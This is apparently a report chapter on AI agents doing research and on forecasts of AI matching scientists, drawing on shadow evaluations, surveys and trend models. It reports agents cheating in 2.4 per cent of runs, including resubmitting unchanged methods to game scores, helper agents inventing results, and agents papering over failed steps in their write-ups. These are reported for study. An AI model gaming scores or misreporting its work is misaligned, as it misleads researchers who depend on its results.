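A complete record of what the system received would help settle such cases, but it would have to include the training data as well as the prompt. It is easier to test systems on questions whose answers people have found but kept off the internet and out of their conversations with AI.

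### Peer review as proof

Developers often cite acceptance by human reviewers as evidence that an AI system can do research. Autoscience's system Carl had three of four papers accepted at workshops in 2025. People approved steps along the way, fixed citations and formatting, and wrote the related work section for one paper. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a leading conference on language processing, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

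Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* why acceptance at a workshop is weak evidence of a paper's quality. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees review some of the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers also don't have to check every technical detail and may know little about the exact subject. Workshops generally have lower standards than the conferences that host them.

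Acceptance is also weak evidence of quality because AI systems can write papers very cheaply. If each paper has a one in ten chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 can expect two acceptances, and the public may never hear about the other 18. Yamada and colleagues themselves warn that such systems could overload reviewers and add noise to the scientific literature. As more AI papers arrive, each is likely to get less attention, which will make acceptance even weaker evidence of quality.

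### Asking the original authors

Kirgis and colleagues tried what they call shadow evaluations. They found researchers who had finished a paper but not yet published it, gave an agent the paper's central question, and had those researchers grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers, using Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 for running the model, a separate computing budget, and internet access. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built on. For example, a hospital might want a warning if a model built on adult patients' records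 started to receive children's.

The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, as well as reviewing the literature, repairing rented machines that kept crashing and running hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

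The agents' scientific judgement was much worse. The agent working on unusual data considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had about 110 hours left, but it never changed direction again and wrote a paper arguing that a detector of this kind wasn't possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

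Both agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and the reviewer they ran themselves never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human graders later criticized, such as the use of hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, although a human researcher with days left and more than half of the model budget unspent might have started again.

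The agents therefore recovered well from errors that stop a program, but badly from a poor choice of experiment. The retry calculation assumes that an agent can tell when a step has failed. These agents were told that a step had failed, and they still kept it and tried to work around it in the write-up.

The study has limits, most of which Kirgis and colleagues point out. It covered only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a failure, and they had only days to work, while the original authors had months.

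The verdicts are still hard to dismiss as prejudice, because AI reviewers found many of the same faults. But the AI reviewers might have rejected any paper, and the test didn't include a good human paper to check whether they could recognise one.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, and it failed too. Sol found a better, real-world dataset, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper also made no new contribution. Stronger models have come out since, and Claude Opus 5.5's results on TasteVal suggest that they use an experimental budget far better, but nobody has yet shown that they would pass a shadow evaluation.

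The agents had some modest successes. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas, and each paper contained a minor result that interested them. The agents also reported negative results honestly. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught the mistake each time.

### Agents against 28 researchers

The same model did far better in a study where people had decided in advance how to score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small language models. These included deception, in which a model states something it knows to be false, and sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief.

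Five agents worked simultaneously on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. Another program checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. All five agents could see which methods had scored best.

The score on each test was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60 to 80 per cent would score 50 per cent, because it closed half of the gap to a perfect rate. Chen and colleagues combined several tests with a geometric mean, which rewards methods that help on all of them. A method that scored 90 per cent on one test and 10 per cent on another would score 30 per cent overall, compared with an ordinary average of 50. If a method made no improvement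 on one of the tests, its overall score would be zero.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

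The contest favored the agents, so their win is less clear than it looks. The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem and kept the best. The scoring rule added to the agents' advantage. An idea that worked well on three tests but slightly worsened a fourth would score zero, and only an agent could correct it on the next attempt.

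Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also favours the agents, because some high scores are lucky, as the retests in the DNA-cloning study showed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. TasteVal was fairer in that its human experts could run experiments and learn from them.

For each of the ten problems, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a test that no agent had seen, so luck doesn't explain the whole improvement. The chosen methods generally worked on larger models too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of the agents' 1,601 recorded runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

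Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results. This suggests that agents don't need much guidance on problems of this kind, although agents in both groups had read the same human research before they began.

Taken with the shadow evaluations, the study suggests that a reliable score makes a large difference to what an agent can do. Opus 4.8 could improve a method for two days when each attempt received a score, but it stopped exploring within hours when it had to decide for itself whether an experiment was convincing. The two studies differ in other ways, including how many agents worked together, so they can't show how much of the contrast is due to the score. The score also required human work, since someone had to decide what counts as deception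 and build tests that a model can't pass by some irrelevant trick.

### AI companies' own research

AI companies have handed more research to agents than anyone else, but most of the evidence about how well this works comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to estimate Claude's share, so the figure depends on how they classified the work and on how the company defined "led".

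Even if the figure is right, it measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. If Claude instantly did work that had taken 26 per cent of a project's time, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps people with work it doesn't lead, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking its work.

OpenAI said in the same month that it had built its automated research intern. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. These successes may be very useful, because an agent that needs occasional help can save a researcher most of a day. But they do not show that the agents could have finished alone, so a success rate that combines them with unaided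 successes would overstate the agents' independence.

Company announcements can also be hard to check against other documents. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page safety report on the models does not mention this contribution.

Chen and colleagues give a more detailed example, though two of them work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They had agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to behave better. Using only about 2,400 training examples, the agents brought its scores close to those of the version Anthropic released. The scores covered only the ten problems in the study, so the result doesn't mean that agents could have done all the safety training.

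How much this matters to AI progress depends partly on how much of a company's research has a clear score. Agents are already good at work that does, such as making a model train faster or answer more coding questions correctly. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving measurable results, agents could do a large share of the research even if they never write a paper that NeurIPS would accept.

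Research on whether an advanced model is safe is one of the harder cases because some of its central questions have no trusted test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could produce convincing safety research with serious mistakes that people and other agents miss, even if no agent intends to deceive. In the shadow evaluations, the original authors could see what was wrong because they had already spent months on the question. A company that asks agents a question nobody has studied will have no such graders, so it could accept a persuasive mistake as a finished project.

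## Forecasts from surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms

Hardly anyone has asked forecasters directly when machines will outperform scientists. Surveys and prediction platforms mostly ask about general machine intelligence or about single achievements, such as solving a famous mathematical problem. Typical forecasts for general machine intelligence fall between the early 2030s and the 2050s, but they are hard to use because changing the question's wording or the respondents can shift them by decades. Machines have progressed in mathematics much faster than forecasters expected. Almost no forecasts about experimental science have reached their target dates.

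### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, each time inviting people who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 researchers took part in 2023, nearly four times as many as in 2022. The 2024 results came out only in September 2026. They cover 1,580 people, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

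AI Impacts' main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that machines could do every task, whether or not anyone would use them for it. AI Impacts tells respondents to leave out tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. It asks other respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation.

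| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (first published as 2059) | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts calculates these dates by averaging, although they are often called medians. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. If three people give chances of 90, 50 and 10 per cent by 2047, the group's date is 2047, although only one of them would have chosen it.

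Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop were due to time passing, and the other 19 to the expected date moving earlier. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, around the time of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mentions an old suspicion that forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, though the data behind it are limited. The last two AI Impacts surveys fit that pattern, but the first two put it much further away.

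The latest figures are also older than their publication date. Respondents answered before AlphaEvolve, TasteVal and any of the AI-assisted proofs that made news in 2026.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

Since occupations consist of tasks, a gap of 56 years is strange. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but the order of their questions may help explain it. Before people who were asked about occupations gave a date for all of them, they had to estimate when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over.

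Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date, while someone who reads "every task" may picture typical tasks and forget the hardest ones. If this is the explanation, the later date is a better answer to both questions as worded.

Some of those who answered about occupations may also have allowed for a disaster, since only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would go on undisturbed. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Or they may have given the date when employers would actually replace people, despite the instructions.

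Another result supports the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. At the same rate, the median area would reach human level in another 19 years. That is close to the 2023 survey's forecast of 24 years for HLMI and far below its forecast of 93 years for all occupations. But each researcher answered about a single area, and one area, such as translation, can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

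The jobs that respondents most often named as likely to be among the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the life, physical and social sciences (77). AI researchers evidently consider scientific work hard to automate. They may be right, or they may know the complications of their own work better than those of nursing or plumbing. But between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for automating AI researchers moved earlier, while the dates for surgeons, salespeople and truck drivers moved later.

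The format of the question affects the forecast even when the event stays the same. AI Impacts asked a random half of the respondents for the year by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the other half for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the people who gave years reached 50 per cent after 17 years, and the people who gave chances reached it after 34. This difference of 17 years is almost as large as the 19 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2016 and 2024. Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

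### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which also surveys members of the public.

In April and May 2026 the panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80 per cent. If this does happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

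People often quote 2050 as the year by which experts give AGI an even chance, but it applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that it does gives

- by 2039, 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 per cent
- by 2050, 0.8 × 0.50 = 40 per cent
- by 2065, 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent

The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. The calculation is rough, because the medians come from separate questions and may be different respondents' answers.

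HLMI, as the AI Impacts survey defines it, covers every task, including physical work, except those in which being human is itself an advantage. The institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical tasks and requires success on only 90 per cent of the rest. AGI should therefore come first, but the panel's date for it is later than the AI researchers' date for HLMI, even though the panel answered more than a year after they did and had seen much better models. The need for panelists to agree may add a few years. Differences in who answered and how probably explain much of the remaining gap.

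### Is 23 per cent a probability?

One of the panel's 2025 questions was closer to science. It described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI shortens years of research to days or weeks, independently develops cures for cancer, outdoes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The third scenario falls between these two.

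The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as the probability the average expert gave the scenario. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, including one who writes as titotal, pointed out that this share is not a probability, and the institute corrected both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

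Two imaginary forecasters, Anna and Ben, could both answer 23 when asked what percentage of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, but for different reasons. Anna is certain that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23 per cent of the panel will choose it. Ben thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that progress will be so dramatic that everyone chooses the rapid scenario, and a 77 per cent chance that nobody does. If the question had been how likely it was that most of the panel would choose that scenario, Anna would have answered 0 and Ben would still have answered 23.

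The critics were right, and the correction matters most to people who want to use the number for planning. A government told that AI has a 23 per cent chance of producing cures for cancer by 2030 might prepare for them, but Anna's answer does not justify those preparations. The original wording would have been harmless only if panelists expected near-unanimity, as Ben does. The institute's AGI question avoids the problem because it is about the chance that more than half of the panel will agree.

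The scenario also combines research with fiction and software, and panelists only have to say which scenario is closest. A panelist could choose the rapid scenario in 2030 because AI had transformed software engineering, even if it had not cured any diseases. So the answer is not a forecast about scientific research, whether or not it is worded correctly.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone who registers can forecast, and it combines their answers into a community prediction. One of its best-known questions is when the first general AI system will appear. The median answer in 2020 was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). By July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

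The Metaculus date moved 30 years in six years, much more than the AI Impacts date moved in eight. Metaculus forecasters can change their answers at any time, so they could take account of results from 2025 and early 2026, while AI Impacts has to wait for its next survey. Metaculus also attracts people who enjoy forecasting and follow AI closely. They may be better informed than the average AI researcher, or they may influence one another, since each can see the community prediction.

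The question's criteria are detailed but have little to do with discovery. They include passing as human in a two-hour conversation, scoring high on exam and programming questions, and assembling a model car from instructions. A system could do all of this without designing an experiment, and a system that made great discoveries in mathematics might be unable to assemble the car.

### Asking people who build AI

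Only one large survey has asked explicitly about a scientific discovery. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of US adults and 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults in August 2026, and Anthropic questioned 1,334 of its employees (NDTV, *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*). In September, after OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof, another survey of 7,613 adults found that 44 per cent of the public expected this. With samples of this size, the five-point rise is too large to be due to chance alone.

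The 39 per cent is the share of people who said yes, not the probability that the public gives to such a discovery. Those people might be certain or only just persuaded. The question was whether AI would be able to make such a discovery, which is hard to settle unless it makes one and experts agree that it is important.

About a quarter of Anthropic's employees and a similar share of the public think that AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten employees expect AI to reach that level by 2027, compared with 38 per cent of the public. TecnoAndroid argues that the employees' better access to AI doesn't explain their optimism, because if it did, they would also rate today's systems more highly than the public does.

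That argument has some merit, but two groups can give the same answer for different reasons. Many members of the public have never used AI at work and may be guessing, while the employees have seen which studies their models can't do. Experience does seem to matter among the public. Fifty-six per cent of those who regularly use AI at work expect it to manage at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, the hardest of which is the Nobel-level discovery, compared with 28 per cent of those who have never used it. But people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to start using it, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

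The median forecast among Anthropic's employees is that AI could do 95 per cent of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. This is probably better informed than their forecast for Nobel-level chemistry or medicine, because they know more about AI development. In both cases, however, they have a financial interest in fast progress, and people who doubted it would be less likely to work there.

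*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then at mathematics and eventually at developing AI, and would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers. Their predictions diverged after that point, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that progress would become explosive. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

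The much larger group of researchers in the AI Impacts surveys was similarly uncertain. They judged the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in less than five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

### Who answers and who doesn't

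Lower expectations outside the companies may also reflect which researchers take part in surveys. The 2024 AI Impacts survey went to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10 per cent. A low response rate can skew the results if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. For example, if one researcher in ten expected HLMI very soon, and these researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up a quarter of the responses.

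Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This makes some kinds of bias less likely, but people with strong opinions about AI may still have replied more often, because nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who leads the surveys argues that critics have underestimated the method, partly because AI Impacts described it too briefly in 2022.

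The invitation list biases the survey in the opposite direction. Researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to in the conferences and journals from which AI Impacts draws its names, so the survey probably underrepresents them. If they share the views of Anthropic's staff, including more of them would bring the HLMI date forward. The mix of countries also affects the result, because in 2023 people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

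A small poll in October 2026 shows how much forecasts can depend on who is asked and how AGI is defined. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five. The median answer is around 2030, decades before the Forecasting Research Institute's date. However, Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower standard than beating the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation. Because the sample was small, each percentage could also be off by about eight points.

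### How the forecasts have done

Forecasts for the individual tasks in the AI Impacts surveys are easier to check than forecasts for HLMI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. About 250 people gave a forecast for each task. The table lists the five tasks closest to research and what had happened on each by the end of November 2026.

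| Task | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it | 2035 | Unclear, since the task doesn't say how complicated the world is |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2035 | Unclear, though agents can do the engineering for whole projects |
| Research and write such a paper | 2042 | One workshop paper passed review in 2025, but the original authors rejected both papers in the 2026 shadow evaluations |
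| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Almost certainly done in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2050 | Done in 2026, if help from mathematicians is allowed |

Both mathematical forecasts were about two decades too late. The proofs about the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes may not count if the survey question referred to a machine working alone, because mathematicians contributed to them. Even under that definition, it seems unlikely that an unaided solution is still 24 years away.

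The researchers also got the order wrong. They expected AI to write a good paper in their own field before it could prove publishable theorems, and a Millennium problem to take longest, but the mathematics came first. They probably judged the tasks by how hard they are for people, since few people could solve a Millennium problem while thousands publish machine-learning papers every year. For AI, it seems to matter more whether a computer can check the answer, as Lean can check a proof.

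Some of the more ordinary forecasts look fairly accurate. In 2023 the group gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could download and fine-tune a language model by itself. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 study, agents trained small models, which takes much the same skill, so this forecast came true a little early.

Judging by later surveys, earlier forecasts were often too optimistic. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. This doesn't prove the earlier forecasts wrong, because the newer ones may be wrong instead, but it is evidence against the idea that experts always underestimate AI progress.

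The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

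A reader commenting under that article gave a reason to be cautious about this result. The score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved just one, but together they had solved three different problems. A model able to solve 14 per cent of such problems would get five or more of 15 right about one time in 20. The question is about the best score by any model, so the chance that at least one gets a high score by luck is greater. Even so, the experts' forecast for 2026 was probably too low.

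In spring 2026 the panel also forecast the longest task that a model would complete with 80 per cent success on METR's tests by the end of the year. The best model could then complete tasks of 1.5 hours at that success rate. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at 3.1 hours. More than four fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by December had therefore occurred within three weeks of the survey's start.

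An institute paper from September 2025 had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). Superforecasters have a good record mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. They missed here on questions of that kind, which suggests that AI progress is unusually hard to predict, even over short periods.

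In 2025, and again nine months later, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how much AI would affect society by 2040. On a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In earlier surveys, when the two groups disagreed, the experts had tended to expect more progress, but by spring 2026 the superforecasters expected AGI sooner than the experts did. They also expected a model that completes eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time to arrive in 2028, while the experts expected it in 2030.

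The Millennium Prize Problems divided the experts more than most subjects did. In 2025 a quarter of the panel put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. If the recent proofs count, a forecast of 81 per cent scores about 0.04 on the squared-error rule, where lower is better, and a forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49. One result can't show who is the better forecaster, since events with a 30 per cent chance sometimes happen. But the institute hopes to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions like these and see what they forecast on other questions, which should be more useful than another median forecast.

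### Do errors on benchmarks imply errors on discovery?

If forecasters keep underestimating benchmark scores because they misjudge how fast models improve, they may also be underestimating scientific discovery, which depends on the same models. The Millennium problems show that forecasters can underestimate real discoveries as well as performance on test questions.

Results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and LiveCodeBench Pro all exceeded the median forecast, but these four misses are weaker evidence of bias than four independent ones would be. An unbiased forecaster should see the outcome exceed her median half of the time, so four independent results would all exceed it one time in 16. These benchmarks are not independent, however, because better models raise scores on all of them. The four misses might amount to little more than one mistake about how good models would become.

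AI also improves fastest on tasks like benchmarks, because developers can train for automatic scores. Mathematics shares this advantage, but laboratory science mostly doesn't. The 2026 shadow evaluations are a reason for caution even about open-ended research done on computers.

Suppose an expert in 2023 expected AI to outperform biologists in 24 years, because AI would take 12 years to learn to reason well enough and automating laboratories would take another 12. If AI learns to reason that well in 6 years instead, and laboratory automation can't start until then, the wait falls to 18 years. If both are already under way and automating laboratories takes the full 24 years, faster progress in reasoning doesn't change the date. The wait would halve to 12 years only if better reasoning also halved the time needed to automate laboratories, for example because AI designed the robots.

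Any correction to the experts' dates has to account for how much the experts have already revised them. Moving a date from the 2023 survey closer adjusts for progress that the respondents hadn't seen, but doing the same to a forecast from 2026 could count that progress twice. There is good reason to bring forward the older forecasts for mathematics and for computer-based research with a clear score. Laboratory science has no comparable series of resolved forecasts, so the record on benchmarks can't show how large the correction should be there.

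## Forecasts from trends and models, and the argument for early arrival

If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, it will be able to do six-month software projects between 2027 and 2030. Several people who build or study AI expect it to take over much of AI research at about the same time. These dates are earlier than most survey forecasts, but they rest mainly on evidence about software, and some of the earliest assume that AI will speed up its own development.

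### Extending METR's trend

A simple extrapolation needs a starting point, a target and a doubling time. The starting point here is the 50 per cent time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives as at least 16 hours. The target is a six-month project, or about 1,000 working hours. To get there, the horizon has to grow 62.5 times, which takes

log₂(1,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 6 doublings

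METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only every 196 days since 2019. In April Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months, and his colleague Eli Lifland put it at 4.5. At these rates, six doublings would take from a year and a half to more than three years.

A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 1,000 hours would still fail at half of these projects. The table therefore also starts from the model's 80 per cent horizon, which was about three hours and would have to double 8.4 times to reach 1,000 hours.

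| If the horizon doubles every | 1,000 hours at 50% success | 1,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late summer 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 months | Spring 2028 | End of 2028 |
| 196 days | Mid-2029 | Late summer 2030 |

The doubling time matters more than the length of the project. A project ten times as long, about five years of work, needs only 3.3 more doublings, which adds 13 months if each doubling takes four months.

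GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, allows a rough check. It came six months after the 16-hour figure, which means the horizon doubled about every four and a half months. At that rate, the 50 per cent horizon reaches 1,000 hours in mid-2028. But the 40-hour figure is second-hand and the 16-hour figure was only a lower bound, so the real growth may have been slower. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought the rapid releases of early 2026 might be the start of an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. The Astra figure gives no sign that the doubling time has shrunk since.

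The bigger problem is applying a trend in software to science, because human working time is a poor measure of difficulty once the kind of work changes. Gabe Gomes, a chemist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American in 2025 that his group's software had spent half an hour on a problem about a chemical reaction that took him more than a year as a graduate student. The best general models then had horizons of about three hours. No single horizon can describe a machine that does one kind of work that takes people a year but fails at another kind that takes them an afternoon.

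Failures are also harder to recognise in science than in software. A company can run ten programs and keep the five that work, but a laboratory given ten research reports, five of them wrong, may need months of experiments to find out which ones are wrong.

### The AI Futures model

An extrapolation like this assumes a fixed doubling time. In the AI Futures Project's model, the doubling time can change as AI does more of the research. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments an AI company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. The company uses what it learns to build better AI systems, which write more of the code and have better research taste, so the next improvement comes sooner.

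Suppose a company runs 100 experiments a month and learns one unit from each. AI coders might raise the number to 150, but no amount of coding will raise it to 10,000, because every experiment needs chips. If the AI's taste then improves until each experiment yields two units, the company learns 300 units a month with the same chips. Automating coding alone therefore soon reaches a limit, and a large acceleration depends on automating taste as well.

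In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder, an AI that a company would choose over all its human coders, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also brought forward by about a year and a half their dates for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would include scientific reasoning.

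New measurements caused much of the change. Both forecasters had previously used a doubling time of 5.5 months, and newly tested models had kept up the faster trend. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the target by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so roughly a third of his revision came from a judgement about what the milestone requires.

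His date also depends on the trend getting faster. Opus 4.6 had an 80 per cent horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026. If a year means 2,000 working hours, the target is 10.7 doublings away. At a steady four months per doubling, AI would reach it in September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. Anyone who accepts METR's data but doubts that AI will accelerate its own progress should expect the later date.

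The forecasters have a short but fairly good track record. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a contest in which 413 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Kokotajlo came 41st. One of his worst results was on RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred. RE-Bench tests research engineering in AI, which is close to the skill his main forecast is about.

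The contestants' combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, while the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were not. The contestants' median date for machines better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. The AI Futures Project comments that, taken naively, these results suggest AI is on course to reach that level in 2030. However, contestants who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later, so predicting one year's benchmark scores evidently doesn't depend much on having the right view of the next ten years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that independent researchers have not validated the influential forecasting models, and recommends testing them as rigorously as economists and climate scientists test theirs.

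### Predictions from people close to the work

OpenAI has the most definite targets. In autumn 2025 it said it would build an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff*, an online discussion of its plans. It announced the intern on schedule, but relied on its own measurements to show that it had met the target. The announcement makes the 2028 target more believable, but going from tasks of a few days under human direction to running a research programme is a much bigger step.

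Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given probabilities, which are easier to score than a target. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. His median is in 2028, with about a 40 per cent chance that it happens later or never. In a talk he published the same month in *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) said that AI is likely to get better "a lot faster than people expect".

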